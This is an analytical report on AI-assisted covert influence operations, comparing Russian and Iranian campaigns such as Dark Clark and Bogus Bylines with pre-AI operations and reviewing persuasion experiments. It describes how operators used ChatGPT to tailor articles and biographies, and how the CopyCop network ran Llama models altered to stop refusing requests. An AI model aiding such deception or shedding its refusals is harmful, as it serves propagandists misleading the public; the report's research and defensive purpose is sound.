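Brandt argues that AI companies should publish threat reports regularly, as social media companies have learned to do over the past decade. Regular reports would create a public record of foreign influence activity, give journalists and academics leads to follow, and help other companies act against the same operators. Meta's action against the Burke Institute's accounts and OpenAI's recognition of the actor behind A2Z are early evidence that reports can help other companies in this way.

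Operators also learn from published reports what to hide. VIGINUM, the French agency, found that Stop News had drastically reduced its use of AI-generated images after Meta and OpenAI published reports on it. OpenAI has described a scam network that removed em-dashes from its text, apparently to hide its use of AI. Companies can limit this by withholding details of how they detect accounts, though outsiders then have less to check.

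Researchers could better judge how much AI matters if every laboratory reported its ordinary cases and failures in a common format, including which routes the operators tried, how long they were active before a ban and what they used the model for. They could then compare operations that used AI heavily with those that used it lightly on the same route. Publishing the current kind of report more often would not settle the question, because companies would still choose the most striking cases. Even complete reporting would cover only operations that used AI, so it could not establish how widely similar operations spread without it.

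## Comparable operations before generative AI

Operations that ran without a chatbot are the best available check on OpenAI's view that Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines resembled campaigns of "the pre-AI age". Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, journalists and researchers had documented operations that hired unwitting staff, forged documents and invented writers. "Pre-AI" is a loose description, because two of these operations used AI-generated faces as profile pictures. But nobody has reported that any of them used a language model to write or edit articles.

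### Unwitting staff and false organisations

OpenAI compared Dark Clark's think tank with PeaceData, a website run by a Russian operation in 2020. PeaceData claimed to be a global news organisation and published in English and Arabic. Stubbs reported for Reuters that it targeted left-wing voters in the United States and Britain. In September 2020, after a tip from the FBI, Facebook removed the operation's 13 accounts and two pages and linked them to people who had worked with Yevgeny Prigozhin's Internet Research Agency.

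Nimmo, François and colleagues analysed the network for Graphika in *IRA Again*. Nimmo now investigates for OpenAI, so the company's comparison is well informed but not independent. The operators invented at least six editors and managers, gave them AI-generated portraits, and then advertised for writers on freelance websites. In one advertisement they offered $75 an article, asked for at least ten "freelancers with the lowest rates" and said they would agree each theme with the author. Some who answered wrote regularly for other outlets, and for others it was their first paid writing job. They appear to have written sincerely, without knowing who was paying them.

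Dark Clark's Social Research Center worked much like PeaceData. In both, an invented manager hired real people, who did honest work on subjects that suited the operators. The main difference is that the centre had employees in Latin America who interviewed experts, while PeaceData bought articles from strangers online. PeaceData also published far more. OpenAI found about 60 articles from the centre, compared with the over 500 in English and over 200 in Arabic that PeaceData published between February and August 2020, though PeaceData copied many of its articles from other sites.

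Groups linked to the Internet Research Agency had hired outsiders before. In March 2020, investigators exposed one, using the name EBLA, that employed Ghanaian activists to write its posts. Graphika's *Step Into My Parler* matched that name to a Russian obscenity, and "PeaceData" sounds like a Russian obscenity too. Better English would not have hidden these jokes, which pointed to Russian authorship.

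Prigozhin's network also used a body that posed as a neutral election monitor. In 2021 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the Association for Free Research and International Cooperation (AFRIC), which it accused of sponsoring phony monitoring missions in several African countries. Like the Social Research Center's interviews, such missions required people who could turn up in person and look impartial. If Dark Clark came from the network Prigozhin left behind, which Lautman considers possible, its operators may have kept using methods they knew.

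Forged leaks are older still. Graphika's *UK Trade Leaks & Secondary Infektion* identified 44 stories that a Russian operation launched between October 2016 and October 2019, many of them based on forged documents or interviews that never took place. In 2014, one of the same operation's invented personas reported an Ebola outbreak in Ukraine, citing a letter supposedly leaked from the Scripps Research Institute, an American laboratory. The supposed author confirmed to Graphika that the letter was fake, according to *Early Experiments with Personas*.

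Among these cases, the closest precedent for the emails to schools in Lima is the pair of rallies that the Internet Research Agency organised in Houston in 2016. The match is not exact, but the agency also got real people to hold an event while it operated from thousands of miles away.

### Invented writers in real publications

In February 2016, someone using the name Alice Donovan emailed a story to CounterPunch, a left-wing American political site, and described herself as "a beginner freelance journalist". CounterPunch rejected it but published five others over the next 20 months. In November 2017, a Washington Post reporter called CounterPunch to ask about an FBI document that described Donovan as a fictitious identity with some connection to Russia. According to CounterVortex, the Post later described her as a "probable Russian troll", citing FBI sources.

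*Go Ask Alice* (CounterPunch, 2017) traced 28 different stories under Alice Donovan's name to more than a dozen websites. CounterPunch's editors also went through their inbox and counted both the submissions they accepted from her and those they rejected. The public record of Bogus Bylines doesn't include how often editors rejected its submissions. CounterPunch accepted one of the seven or eight pieces Donovan sent in 2016 and four of the four or five she sent in 2017, or about two in five overall.

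Donovan's pitches were simple. She used the subject line "Submission", asked in a short note whether the site might be interested, and sent articles that more or less followed its published guidelines. The Iranian operators took more trouble. According to *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026), they had ChatGPT assess a draft against a particular outlet's guidelines and suggest revisions, approved the revisions, and then asked for a covering email. That probably helped, but Donovan's success suggests that small political sites do not require a polished pitch.

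The network around "Raphael Badani" is a closer match for Bogus Bylines because it used many names and reached larger publications. Badani, supposedly a geopolitical risk consultant, wrote a column for Newsmax, an American conservative outlet. *Right Wing Media Outlets Duped by a Middle East Propaganda Campaign*, a 2020 Daily Beast article, identified him as one of at least 19 invented commentators. In about a year from July 2019, they placed more than 90 opinion pieces in 46 publications, including the Washington Examiner, The Jerusalem Post and the South China Morning Post. The articles praised the United Arab Emirates and called for a tougher line on Qatar, Turkey and Iran. It is not known who ran the network.

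Its operators gave the writers false careers. One claimed on LinkedIn to have reported for the Associated Press, and another claimed a doctorate from the National University of Singapore. Most of the writers also contributed to two websites, The Arab Eye and Persia Now, which seem to have belonged to the operation. The Iranian operators invented similar backgrounds for their writers with less work. Mina notes that "Michael Harrison" had profiles on Medium, X and Facebook, and that ChatGPT wrote his professional biography.

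International Policy Digest published articles from both the Badani network and Bogus Bylines. In September 2019 it removed an article by one of the Badani network's writers after criticism of its sourcing, but by November it was publishing another of the network's writers. Greyman-Kennard found that it later ran the work of "Noah Lamington", one of the seven Bogus Bylines names. The Badani network needed no chatbot to deceive the outlet, so the outlet's weakness cannot be attributed to AI.

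The known Iranian precedent is less similar. The Forward's article *Fake journalists spread anti-Israel disinformation, may be part of Iranian plot* described another Daily Beast investigation, which found that three invented journalists had spread dozens of stories hostile to Israel and the United States. These personas posted the stories on social media as if reputable outlets had published them, and some reached legitimate news sites. The methods were consistent with a known campaign aligned with Iran, but that does not prove Iran was responsible.

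These operators faked publication instead of persuading editors to publish their work. That fits Darren Linvill's view that an Iranian operation would have struggled a few years ago to write convincingly for legitimate outlets, since operators who couldn't satisfy an editor would have had good reason to avoid one. But they may also have preferred fakes because a famous outlet's name adds more to a false news report than a small magazine's name adds to an opinion column.

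### How operators obtained fluent English

Operators who wrote poor English could hire good writers or copy their work, and PeaceData did both. In its first months it reproduced articles from sympathetic sites, including 32 from MintPress News and 28 from the World Socialist Web Site. When its staff rewrote material themselves, they made mistakes, such as the headline "Calls to reduse GHG emissions are not anti-free market". "Alex Lacusta", its most active invented editor, usually introduced links on Facebook with sentences taken from the articles. Nimmo and colleagues thought this might be a way to avoid such errors.

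Hiring freelancers solved the language problem, but every writer could later describe how the operation had recruited and instructed them. At PeaceData's rate, 100 articles would cost $7,500, which is little for a government or a commercial propagandist, though a writer skilled enough for a national newspaper would presumably charge more.

Donovan's operators copied other writers' work without credit. One article on Ukraine opened with three paragraphs from The Guardian, and another, on Montenegro, took its opening from one writer and its ending from a second. The sentences that seemed to be the operators' own had small oddities, such as misplaced indefinite articles and "$60 million USD". CounterPunch found the originals by searching the web for phrases from the stories. It never established who Donovan was, but it took her work down because of the plagiarism.

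ChatGPT reduces both risks. It can give a Persian speaker fluent English without a freelancer who might talk about the work, and its text need not contain passages that a search engine can match to someone else's article. This is the clearest advantage the Iranian operators had over Donovan's. But using ChatGPT created another risk, because OpenAI could read their requests.

The Badani network shows that some operators could get publishable English in quantity before generative AI. Marc Owen Jones, an academic in Qatar, had noticed suspicious posts. The Daily Beast reported that the two websites shared a Google Analytics account and an internet address, and that one writer was a man in some biographies and a woman in others. Its investigation did not rely on clumsy prose or copied text. The operators may have been native English speakers or have hired some, so their success does not show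 that a team of Persian speakers could have done the same.

It is harder to say how much fluency matters to editors, and the evidence from CounterPunch is mixed. Over the previous year it had rejected dozens of articles by Sophie Mangal, who wrote for a site called Inside Syria Media Center, largely because her prose was awkward. This supports Linvill, because it shows that editors do turn down poor English. Yet CounterPunch published one of Mangal's articles when Donovan submitted it word for word as her own. Good timing and a sympathetic byline had made up for the prose. The editors later explained that the Syria pieces had arrived when they wanted a range of views on President Trump's first big military action, and that they liked to encourage young writers.

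### How far the earlier operations spread

PeaceData had little success with the public. Its English Facebook page had 198 likes when Facebook removed it. The Arabic page had 14,000, but these are doubtful, since one post drew eight likes on 19 May 2020 and an almost identical post drew over 9,600 the next day. Popular Resistance, an American activist site, republished five PeaceData articles, and its tweet of one got two retweets and four likes. Donovan had only 49 Twitter followers after 20 months.

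The writers in the Badani network also had a few dozen followers at most, but other people spread their work. Ryan Fournier, who co-founded Students for Trump, promoted an article about Qatar to nearly a million followers. Nathalie Goulet, a French senator, publicly approved of one that attacked Facebook for appointing the Nobel laureate Tawakkol Karman to its oversight board. When The Daily Beast told her who had written it, she replied, "Easy to tell after".

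The newspapers alone would put this network in Category 4 of the Breakout Scale. Goulet's endorsement would arguably put it in Category 5, a rating OpenAI first gave to Dark Clark. This network may fit Category 5 better than Dark Clark does, because Goulet endorsed the invented writer's own argument, while the Polish politician in the Dark Clark case reacted to news of an event at a school in Peru. The network therefore probably reached Dark Clark's level in 2020 without ChatGPT.

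### Output before and after

| Operation | Invented people | Articles | Outlets | Period | Who wrote the text | What exposed it | Furthest spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice Donovan, probably Russia | 1 | 28 stories | More than a dozen | Feb 2016 – Oct 2017 | Operators, with much plagiarism | FBI monitoring; copied text | Small political sites |
| Badani network, operator unknown | At least 19 | Over 90 | 46 | July 2019 – mid-2020 | Unknown | Suspicious posts, false careers, linked websites | Large newspapers; a French senator |
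| PeaceData, Russia | At least 6 | Over 700 | Its own site; a few reprints elsewhere | Feb – Aug 2020 | Freelancers; other sites' authors | FBI tip to Facebook | Reprints on activist sites |
| Three false journalists, possibly Iran | 3 | Dozens | Social media | Unclear | Unknown | Likeness to a known campaign | Some legitimate news sites |
| Dark Clark, Russia | 1 known | Over 60 from its think tank | Its own think tank | Unclear | Mostly unwitting local staff | Reports written with ChatGPT | A Polish politician, through a separate episode |
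| Bogus Bylines, Iran | 7 | Nearly 100, with reprints | About a dozen | July 2025 – Oct 2026 | Drafts of unknown origin, revised with ChatGPT | ChatGPT accounts | Small magazines and a local newspaper |

CounterPunch's bibliography of Donovan's work lists about 50 appearances, including reprints and two translations. For a rough comparison with the output of Bogus Bylines, this total is fairer than a count without reprints because OpenAI also counted reprints.

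| Operation | Articles per invented writer | Articles per month | Articles per invented writer per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donovan, separate stories | 28 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Donovan, all appearances | About 50 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Badani network | 4.7 | 7.5 | 0.4 |
| Bogus Bylines, all appearances | 14 | 6–7 | 0.9 |

PeaceData published about 100 articles a month, but its invented staff posed as editors while other people wrote them, so the number of articles per persona would be meaningless.

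The average Bogus Bylines author published more than twice as many articles per month as the average invented writer in the Badani network. This isn't evidence that AI caused the difference, because Donovan, a single invented writer with no chatbot, was published more than twice as often each month as the average Bogus Bylines author. The Iranian operation and the Badani network published about the same number of articles per month.

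These ratios are a poor measure of labour because one employee can write under several invented names, or several employees can share one. Monthly output also depends on how many pieces editors accept, which is one reason PeaceData could publish so much more on a site it controlled. The outbreak of war in 2026 also affects the Bogus Bylines figure. The totals depend, too, on how thoroughly someone searched. The Daily Beast found "at least" 19 writers, and finding a twentieth with one article would lower the average.

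AI could still have added a lot even though output barely changed. If, for example, the Badani network needed ten people to place seven or eight articles a month and the Iranian operators needed two, ChatGPT may have saved a great deal of work that article counts don't measure. Testing this would require the number of staff, hours worked and rejected pitches, ideally for the same team before and after it began using a chatbot. Nobody has published such figures for any of these operations.

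The older cases are also a biased sample. They are known only because somebody noticed them, and they appear here because they resemble the 2026 operations. An Iranian team that wrote poor English in 2018 and had every article rejected would have left no bylines to find. The earlier successes show that operators could do these things without AI, but they probably make it look easier than it was.

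### What ChatGPT made easier

Almost everything notable about Dark Clark has a precedent. Russian operators had already hired unwitting writers through invented managers, circulated forged leaks and drawn real people into staged events. The main exception in the public record is writing reports for a superior, and that may only be because outsiders seldom saw such reports before operators began typing them into ChatGPT. ChatGPT may have made some Spanish-language forgeries easier to write, but the older cases include little to compare them with.

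Bogus Bylines also used an old method, which the Badani network had carried out on a similar scale in more prominent publications. ChatGPT seems to have made it easier for operators whose own language is Persian to produce long, fluent English articles without hiring a writer or plagiarizing. It also made it quicker to fit each piece to an outlet's guidelines and to create supporting detail. In 2020 The Daily Beast could identify an AI-generated portrait by its oddly smooth ear and consult a dentist about the teeth, whereas the evidence that Ervin Hoskins's portrait was AI-generated came from OpenAI's own verification tool.

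Better writing did not protect the false identities. According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), the name Michael Harrison had already come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. Similarly, The New York Times described a Facebook account under Donovan's name as fake in September 2017, five weeks before CounterPunch published her again. In both periods, an editor was more likely to catch the deception by checking the writer than by judging the prose.

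ChatGPT's value to the Iranian operators therefore depended on whether they already had a competent and discreet English writer. If they did, they could probably have placed many of the same articles without the chatbot, which saved them time and meant one fewer person who could expose the operation. If they didn't, they would have had to copy existing text or submit weaker prose, and CounterPunch's rejections of Mangal suggest that some editors would have turned them down.

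## Experiments and field studies of AI-written propaganda

Comparing Bogus Bylines with older operations cannot show how much AI added, because the operators, outlets and events all differed. Researchers have tried to hold more of these factors constant. Some followed a real operation as it began to use a language model, which preserves real conditions but does not control for other changes inside the operation. Others paid people to read or discuss AI-written arguments, which isolates the effect of the text but does not test whether operators could find an audience.

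### A propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly looked like an American news site, with a professional layout and invented journalists. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub revealed that it belonged to a Russian influence operation. Its operators at first copied articles from other sites, mostly The Gateway Pundit, an American hyperpartisan site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster, changing little except the name of the source. From 20 September 2023 they had a language model rewrite articles instead, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, dated the switch to that day because the text stopped matching other web pages word for word and one article published then carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

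The researchers analysed 22,889 DC Weekly articles from April to November 2023, or about 650 a week. Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 pieces a week at its height in 2016 with a staff of 400, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. This comparison is only a rough guide to the labour that automation can save, because the agency's output included memes and fake personas, and nobody has reported how many people ran DC Weekly.

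After DC Weekly switched to AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its more active period before the switch. Wack and colleagues chose that baseline because output had slumped in the two months before the switch, and measuring from the slump would have exaggerated the gain. Since output had already slumped, something else was evidently changing at the site, perhaps its staff or its software, and there was no similar site without AI to compare it with. The researchers accept that other internal changes may have contributed to the increase.

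The rise in output is surprising, because copying an article takes less work than having a model rewrite it. A shortage of writers cannot have limited the site's output before. AI more likely helped by making more sources usable. The operators had relied on a few sites that already had the slant they wanted, whereas a model could add that slant to a mainstream article or translate a Russian one. Notes the model left in published articles show that the operators also had it score stories for importance, which may have helped them choose stories faster.

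Wack and colleagues also found a wider range of topics. They used a statistical model to estimate each article's share of each of 28 topics, then calculated the entropy of those shares, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is topic i's share. Entropy is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as an article covers more topics. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Strictly, this means that individual articles mixed more topics, since a site that covered all 28 topics but only one per article would score zero. The longer list of source sites is better evidence that coverage broadened.

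The extra output does not seem to have made the articles less effective. The researchers showed American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after it, and included 880 respondents in the analysis. Articles from both periods raised agreement with their main claims. The older ones raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and respondents found the site equally credible in both periods.

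This is consistent with OpenAI's view in May 2024 that its models helped operators produce more text with fewer language mistakes. The older DC Weekly articles, however, were copied from other outlets, so the survey compared AI text with professional writing rather than the operators' own. Matching professionals is a respectable result for such an early model, but it does not show how much better AI text was than the operators' own English, which is the comparison that matters most for Bogus Bylines. Darren Linvill co-wrote the study, so it is not fully independent of his comments on the 2026 operations.

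DC Weekly had its greatest successes with invented stories. Its operators helped to spread more than a dozen, including one that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated that story on social media, among them members of the US Congress. Wack and colleagues think that the rewritten news served mainly to make the site look like a working newsroom.

The yacht story would probably meet the condition for Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, because politicians repeated it. In the tally of OpenAI's cases, no operation that relied on its own website got above Category 3. DC Weekly, which is outside that sample, may be an exception, although the wider network also used media outlets in West Africa, Turkey, India and Egypt. The case suggests that AI could increase reach indirectly, by cheaply filling out a false front that lends credibility to a few important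 stories. Dark Clark's operators paid local researchers for much the same purpose.

### How readers judged AI-written articles

The standard experiment on AI-written propaganda, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The researchers took six short articles from covert campaigns that probably originated in Iran or Russia and had GPT-3 write three articles on the subject of each. For each subject, they gave the model a sentence or two from the original and three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style. Respondents read articles on two subjects and gave their opinions on the other four without reading anything, which provided a control group.

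| What respondents read | Agreed with the article's main claim | Increase over no article |
|---|---|---|
| No article on the subject | 24.4% | – |
| All GPT-3 articles | 43.5% | 19.1 points |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% | 21.2 points |
| GPT-3 articles from prompts edited by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% | 22.0 points |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 points |
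| Best of three GPT-3 articles per subject, from edited prompts | 52.7% | 28.3 points |

Reading any of these articles made far more difference than whether a person or GPT-3 wrote it. The original propaganda beat the unselected GPT-3 articles by 3.9 points, while reading any article produced an increase of at least 19 points. The highest figure overstates AI's persuasiveness. The researchers picked the best articles after seeing how respondents had reacted, but a propagandist would have to guess which of three drafts would work best.

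The increases are large partly because of the topics. Few respondents would have known much about the claim that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border, for example. Opinions on a familiar policy are probably harder to change. Respondents also answered right after reading, before they could have seen a rebuttal.

Goldstein and colleagues also asked whether each article was well written and whether its author's first language was English. GPT-3's articles did at least as well as the original propaganda on both questions, even though GPT-3 is far weaker than current models. This supports the claim that AI improves fluency, but the originals contained typing and grammatical errors, and only 52.4% of respondents thought them well written. Better prose made the articles only slightly more persuasive. Agreement rose by about three points when a fluent English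 speaker corrected the examples given to GPT-3 and stated the main claim clearly.

Shorter AI-written texts are even harder to distinguish from human writing. The same paper on election disinformation cites a test in which 697 people could not tell GPT-3's tweets from tweets written by people.

These results concern ordinary readers, who have different reasons than editors to care about AI. A reader who suspects that a chatbot wrote a column may still find it convincing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. An editor with a rule against AI-written submissions, such as PeaceVoice's, would reject the same column on suspicion alone. Text that looks human may therefore help an operation more with editors than with readers.

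### French sites that published their instructions

How polished AI-written propaganda is also depends on whether anyone checks the text. For *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), Icard, Vuichard and colleagues collected 2,646 French articles, dated December 2024 to December 2025, from 84 websites that imitated news outlets. The sites belonged to CopyCop, a network that spreads material for the pro-Russian operation Storm-1516.

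On 50 of the 84 sites, the researchers found articles containing traces of the instructions given to a language model. One article, about Jeffrey Epstein, included a ten-point checklist on which the model had marked its own compliance. The instructions included rewriting a source article in French, leaving out other media, condemning President Macron and writing positively about Vladimir Putin. Other articles lapsed into English or a mixture of languages, as in "But may be que". The researchers' software flagged 238 articles, or 9% of the collection. The researchers did not test the software against human judgements, so the share is approximate.

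The researchers compared this material with 2,385 articles from the French newspaper group SIPA Ouest-France. Quotations appeared in 11% of sentences in the propaganda and 32% in the newspapers. The propaganda was also vaguer, more negative and more opinionated. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of AI on writing, because it sets propaganda against journalism. Some of the differences also follow from the operators' instructions, since a model told to leave out other media will quote fewer sources.

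Nearly 10% of the propaganda articles shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of the newspaper articles. The number of articles therefore overstates how much new material the operators produced.

The mistakes on these sites were visible to French readers but stayed online, probably because nobody had to approve an article before publication. The Iranian operators behind Bogus Bylines had to satisfy outside editors, and they reviewed ChatGPT's revisions before sending a piece. The same kind of technology can therefore produce text of different quality depending on where operators want to publish it. Some of the polish in Bogus Bylines should be credited to the operators' decision to pitch to outside editors, which gave them a reason to check their work.

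CopyCop also illustrates how much AI use OpenAI may be unable to see. Insikt Group, a threat research team at the security company Recorded Future, concluded that the operators ran versions of Meta's Llama 3 on their own machines, including some altered to stop refusing requests. Icard and colleagues tested this by having seven models rewrite the articles, since a model usually makes fewer changes to AI-written text than to human writing. Three Llama models gave the results expected under Insikt Group's theory, but so did two models from the Mistral family, which nobody had suspected. The test therefore supports the theory but does not show that Llama in particular was used.

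*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests 17 models from eight providers with material from real Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations, partly to find out which ones decline to reproduce it. Such tests are useful for comparing commercial services, but they matter less when operators can alter a model to remove its refusals.

### Persuasion in conversation

The largest recent experiments have tested persuasive conversations with chatbots rather than articles. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after a model tried to change their minds in conversation.

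In a smaller part of this work, which is the most relevant to the October operations, some participants read a 200-word message written by AI instead of having a conversation with it. A conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message when GPT-4o wrote both, and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. Those figures imply that the message moved opinion by about seven points and a conversation by about ten. Bogus Bylines supplied articles and comments, so seven points is the better guide to what its text might do, though a newspaper column differs from a short message in a survey.

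The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to concentrate on facts and evidence. This made them 27% more persuasive than telling them to be as persuasive as possible, but it also made some models less accurate. With a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the factual instruction, compared with 78% under the others. A propagandist would probably accept lower accuracy in exchange for more persuasion. Adapting arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The Iranian operators instead adapted their articles to outlets, which could matter more because an editor decides whether an article reaches readers.

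Propagandists may not need the best commercial model to be persuasive. The researchers improved a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, by having another model choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. Its persuasive effect rose from about six points to nine, which matched or exceeded that of an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. However, they built the model that chose the replies using data from more than 56,000 persuasive conversations, which few propagandists would have.

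In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against skilled people in experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. Ordinary members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points, and elite competitive debaters moved them by 8.3. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and competed for cash prizes. Coaching the debaters narrowed the gap but did not close it.

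The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' speed and length. It normally sent 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. With the limits, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

Speed matters much less in a newspaper column, because readers do not see how long the author took and the same word limit applies to a person and a chatbot. The 2026 experiments are therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT's columns would persuade readers better than a competent human's. The experiments on articles are more relevant, and they found AI and human writing roughly equally persuasive. The conversational results would matter more if operators had chatbots talk to their targets. Hackenburg and colleagues note that some covert operations reportedly now do this, but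 neither Dark Clark nor Bogus Bylines is known to have done so.

The effects also faded. One month after the 2025 conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original change remained. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the later experiments, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. If the seven-point effect of a written message faded as quickly as the AI's, about one point would be left.

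### Why persuasive text can still have little influence

How many minds an article changes depends on how many people read it and how likely each reader is to be persuaded. Experiments measure only persuasiveness, because the researchers supply the readers, while OpenAI's case reports mostly concern audience size. AI text can therefore be persuasive and still reach very few people. CyberScoop quotes a Recorded Future analyst who saw at most "a handful or so of views per post" for articles from the Russian Doppelganger campaign. With so few readers, even text that persuaded one in five would have changed very few minds.

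If an article had 1,000 readers and the percentages from Goldstein and colleagues applied to them, the original propaganda would persuade 230 people and the best AI version 283. With 2,000 readers, the original would persuade 460. Real audiences vary far more than that. In OpenAI's Fish Food case, the audiences for tweets from one prompt differed by a factor of more than 2,600. No experiment described here found a difference nearly that large between AI and human writing.

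This supports OpenAI's emphasis on distribution, but the research also covers persuasion, while OpenAI's assessment covers only reach. The experiments give good reason to think that AI-assisted material can change readers' minds, at least briefly. Low engagement does not prove that an operation is harmless, since an article can persuade people who never react to it.

Survey results probably overstate the effect on a typical reader, though. Researchers pay participants to read carefully, while someone scrolling through a news site may stop after the headline. Readers also choose outlets that suit their views. In the 2025 experiments, AI moved opinions by 9.4 points on average, but by 15.2 among people who had disagreed at the start. The Iranian articles therefore probably had less effect in a sympathetic outlet such as Middle East Monitor.

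The experiments could also understate AI's influence in other ways. Goldstein and colleagues measured the effect of a single article, but an operation can repeat a claim many times. People are more likely to believe a statement they have encountered before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes how AI could exploit this by rewording one message for many accounts, so that it no longer looks copied. Bogus Bylines' seven invented authors could have had a similar effect on anyone who read several of them, but it is not known whether anyone did.

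Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect AI to help less capable actors mainly by making propaganda easier to produce, while lasting changes in public opinion remain difficult to achieve on a large scale. An Iranian team without a good English writer would be one such actor. But when an operation pitches articles to editors, better prose may also increase its reach by persuading them to publish.

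Surveys of the public cannot measure whether ChatGPT's revisions helped the articles get published. Researchers could test this by asking editors to judge submissions, some in an operator's original English and some revised by ChatGPT, without telling them which were which. The difference in acceptance rates would show how much of the articles' reach depended on AI.
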